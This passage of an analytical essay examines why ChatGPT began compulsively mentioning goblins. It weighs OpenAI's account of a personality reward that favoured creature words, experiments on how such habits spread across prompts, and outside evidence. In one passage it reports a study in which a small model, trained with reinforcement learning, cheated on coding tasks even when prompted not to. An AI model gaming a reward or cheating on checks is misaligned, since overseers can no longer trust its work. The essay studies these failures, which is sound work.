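People produce a similar drift. Hintze and colleagues point to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments, in which stories passed from person to person came to fit what the participants already expected. The final scenes in an AI chain may still reflect what is typical for that system. According to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic*, Hintze thinks these scenes come largely from what people photograph. In runs of up to 1,000 cycles, the pictures sometimes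 switched from one stock scene to another after several hundred steps.

This explanation is plausible, because lighthouses and cathedrals are popular subjects for photographs. If it is right, the image models picked up a human convention that the story-writing models could not have learned from how often lighthouses appear in novels. But Hintze and colleagues did not count the scenes in the training pictures. They propose training models on different collections and checking whether the final scenes change. Until someone does this, we can't rule out that the lighthouses in the pictures and those in the stories are unrelated.

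## Why ChatGPT began mentioning goblins

Outside researchers can't inspect the private data used to train commercial models, but OpenAI could examine its own when ChatGPT developed a habit of comparing things to goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to make one optional personality more playful.

ChatGPT mentioned goblins in answers on ordinary subjects. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

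### The rise and the Nerdy personality

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

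"Goblin" was therefore 2.75 times as common as before, but the text of OpenAI's post gives no absolute rates. A rise from 1 to 2.75 responses per 100,000 would be the same percentage increase as a rise from 1 to 2.75 per 100. OpenAI did not find the level alarming at the time.

Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reported that some users complained of seeing the word in "almost every conversation". A second analysis found that mentions were especially common in conversations with users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. This setting added a system prompt (instructions the model receives before the user's message) that described the model as a nerdy, playful mentor and told it to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

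Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives its rate relative to the ChatGPT average:

Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7

All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342

Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the others (26.7 / 0.342). OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. But a prompt that asks for playful language could lead to more mentions of goblins even if no reward had favoured them, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games.

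Because the gap is so large, greater use of Nerdy could explain part of the earlier 175% rise. At these rates, if Nerdy's share of responses had doubled from 1.25% to 2.5%, goblin mentions across ChatGPT would have risen by about 49% without any change in the model. OpenAI doesn't report how popular the setting was before and after GPT-5.1, so the size of this effect is unclear.

### What the reward favoured

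OpenAI suspected that the mentions of goblins came from training its models to follow personality instructions. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers a model wrote during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out among those used to score the answers, because it tended to score the ones with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

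A reward with no such tendency would favour the creature words in about half the datasets. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, and with 21, it means that 16 favoured the creature words. Chance alone would produce 16 or more out of 21 only 1.3% of the time. However, OpenAI singled out this reward after looking at others, and the more rewards one examines, the more likely it is that at least one will stand out by chance. The post also doesn't give the size of the score difference.

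Even a small difference in score could greatly increase how often goblins appear. Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and those answers each score 0.2 higher than the rest. Under the formula for preference optimisation given earlier, with β = 0.05, the optimal generator would mention goblins in about 5% of its answers.

The audit doesn't show that the word "goblin" itself raised the score. Answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and the jokes around the word may have raised the score instead. Replacing "goblin" with a plain noun and scoring the answers again would test this. The habit could grow in either case, because training raises the probability of a whole high-scoring answer, including words that didn't affect the score.

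### How the habit left its setting

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. During training, it tracked how often creature words appeared with and without that prompt, and the rate rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, a fourfold increase could take mentions from 1% to 4% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.04% without it.

A proportional rise leaves the ratio between the two rates unchanged, so this stage of training probably did not create the 78-fold gap. The gap more likely came from the prompt, the people who chose the setting, or earlier training. OpenAI's evidence that the reward was the cause is therefore mainly the audit and the parallel rise, but another change in training could have increased both rates at once. Training a second copy of the model without the Nerdy reward would help rule this out, but the post doesn't describe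 such a test.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the models to imitate nerdy answers that all mentioned goblins, using the same system prompt for every example, then tested them with other prompts.

When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers with the training prompt and in 39.4% with other prompts. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit spread very little, since mentions were 61.9 percentage points more common with that prompt than with others.

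That result seems to contradict OpenAI's account, but a model's earlier training made a large difference. Zhao and colleagues also trained models on goblin answers with no system prompt, then on more goblin answers with one of three system prompts. The table shows the average share of answers that mentioned goblins.

| Training on goblin answers | Tested with the particular prompt | Tested with other prompts |
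|---|---|---|
| With the particular prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with the particular prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training with a particular prompt raised mentions under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0% in a model that already had the habit, but had almost no effect on them in a model that didn't. ChatGPT's models already mentioned goblins sometimes without the Nerdy prompt, so they may have been closer to the model with the habit, though their starting rate was probably far lower.

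Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant that appears without special instructions, and that this persona influences its behaviour under every prompt. If training changes the default persona, the effects should therefore spread to other prompts. They measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state before training. Across four behaviours, training under prompts that moved it further tended to produce habits that spread less, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

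These models learned by imitation, while OpenAI's learned from a reward. Zhao and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning, but on cheating in coding tasks. After training with a prompt that described an expert programmer, Qwen3-4B cheated in 49.8% of answers with that prompt and in 53.6% with a prompt that told it not to cheat. A rewarded habit can therefore spread to other prompts, though an expert programmer may be closer to the default assistant than a nerdy mentor is.

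### Goblins in the next model's training data

The habit could also spread because OpenAI used answers its models had written during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, while most mentions of frogs were relevant to the conversation.

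Imitation alone would tend to keep a habit at its existing rate. The habit becomes more common if the developer's selection process favours answers that contain it. Suppose 1% of answers mention goblins, and an answer with a goblin is twice as likely as any other to become a training example. If each new model mentions goblins as often as its training examples do, the rate rises to 2.0% after one round, 3.9% after two and 7.5% after three.

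Reusing a model's answers as training data can also separate a style from the prompt that produced it. If a developer saves a playful answer without its Nerdy prompt, the next model learns to give such answers to everyone. OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept the prompts with the reused answers. OLMo's stock names may have spread in a similar way.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking's responses fell. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so these changes came too late for it.

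Mentions of goblins and gremlins rose again in GPT-5.5, which never offered the Nerdy personality. Changes in Nerdy's popularity can't explain this increase, which is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the setting. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested the model in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked for a unicorn drawn in text characters and got something more like a goblin.

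OpenAI gave Codex an instruction not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. This suppresses the habit without retraining the model, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the references back. Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist interviewed by Northeastern Global News (2026), blamed the episode on pressure to release new models with limited capacity to test them.

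Zhao and colleagues tested a way to prevent this kind of spread during training. They added a KL penalty that discouraged changes in the model's answers when it had no system prompt but allowed changes under the training prompt. With "You are a helpful assistant" as the training prompt, Qwen3-4B's goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. Developers can use this method without knowing in advance which habit might spread.

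Newer models could show whether OpenAI's changes worked. In August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) announced new models to replace GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. If OpenAI removed the reward and the creature-filled examples before training the new models, they should mention goblins less often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Evidence from outside OpenAI

The model-comparison site LMArena confirmed the habit from its own traffic. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post from the day after the goblins drew wide attention online, quotes the site as saying it had plotted the use of creature words by successive GPT models. LMArena did not use OpenAI's instruction against creature words. Its data support OpenAI's report that the use of these words rose, but don't test OpenAI's explanation for the rise.

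*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* also describes a small experiment in which five GPT models answered each question ten times. Asked for a favourite word starting with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.5 never did. When asked what they would want to discuss in a conversation about fantasy, the models mentioned goblins only twice in 50 answers.

The experiment might easily have missed the habit. If 1% of a model's answers mention goblins, a set of ten answers will contain no mention about 90% of the time. Most of the questions also left no room for a metaphor. A model's stated favourites are also not good evidence of what it writes unprompted. When asked whether goblins were good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "Bad" all ten times without a system prompt and "Good" all ten times with Codex's system prompt, but neither answer reveals much about how often it will mention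 them.

One user's chat history suggests that the habit began before GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) reports finding "gremlin" in a GPT-4o answer from November 2024 and "goblin" in a chat from March 2025, both in the writer's own records. OpenAI acknowledges that the pattern may have started before GPT-5.1. A single chat history can't show how common the words were, but it suggests that the Nerdy reward strengthened an existing habit.

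The model probably learned the metaphor from people. Ace Linguist points to users of the social network Tumblr, who call themselves goblins and gremlins, and notes that OpenAI reportedly made a deal for Tumblr data in 2024. That link is speculative, and these creatures have a longer history in computing. A commenter on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes an early Unix manual in which a gnome deep in the system collects the characters a user types. Reinforcement learning can reward a mention of goblins only after the model has written one, so it may explain why goblins became common but not how the model learned to use them.

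### Whose taste the goblins matched

OpenAI doesn't specify in its post what produced the Nerdy reward. Mother Jones describes it as based on rankings by human evaluators, and eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* attributes the high scores to human reviewers, but the post supports neither claim. Before OpenAI published its explanation, the blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a couple of raters had been especially fond of goblins. He was right that feedback in training had amplified the metaphor, but it is still unknown whether any rater liked goblins.

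The answer affects what the case shows about human taste. If people chose the goblin answers, the model may have exaggerated something they enjoyed. If a model judge scored answers against a description of the Nerdy personality, the preference could have come from the judge. A reward model trained on human choices could also have learned that playful writing often mentions creatures, and then scored those mentions too highly. In each case, a reward for playfulness would favour one sign of it that is easy to repeat, much as image scorers designed to measure quality favoured attractive faces.

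Users' preferences are just as uncertain. The complaints that led to the first investigation were about overfamiliarity, and OpenAI does not report whether people rated answers with creatures higher or lower. It says the habit is delightful or annoying, depending on whom you ask. Without user ratings, it is hard to call this overoptimisation, which requires people to find the output worse as its reward rises.

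Repetition probably matters more than any single mention. OpenAI concedes that one "little goblin" can be charming, but the same joke in every conversation may not be. Researchers could test this by giving people a series of answers, with the creatures either left in or replaced by ordinary metaphors, and asking them to rate the answers as they go. Some people would probably prefer the goblins. One commenter on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* had asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour and told GPT-5.5 that they liked its goblins. Goblins and tiny hats then appeared in every other reply.
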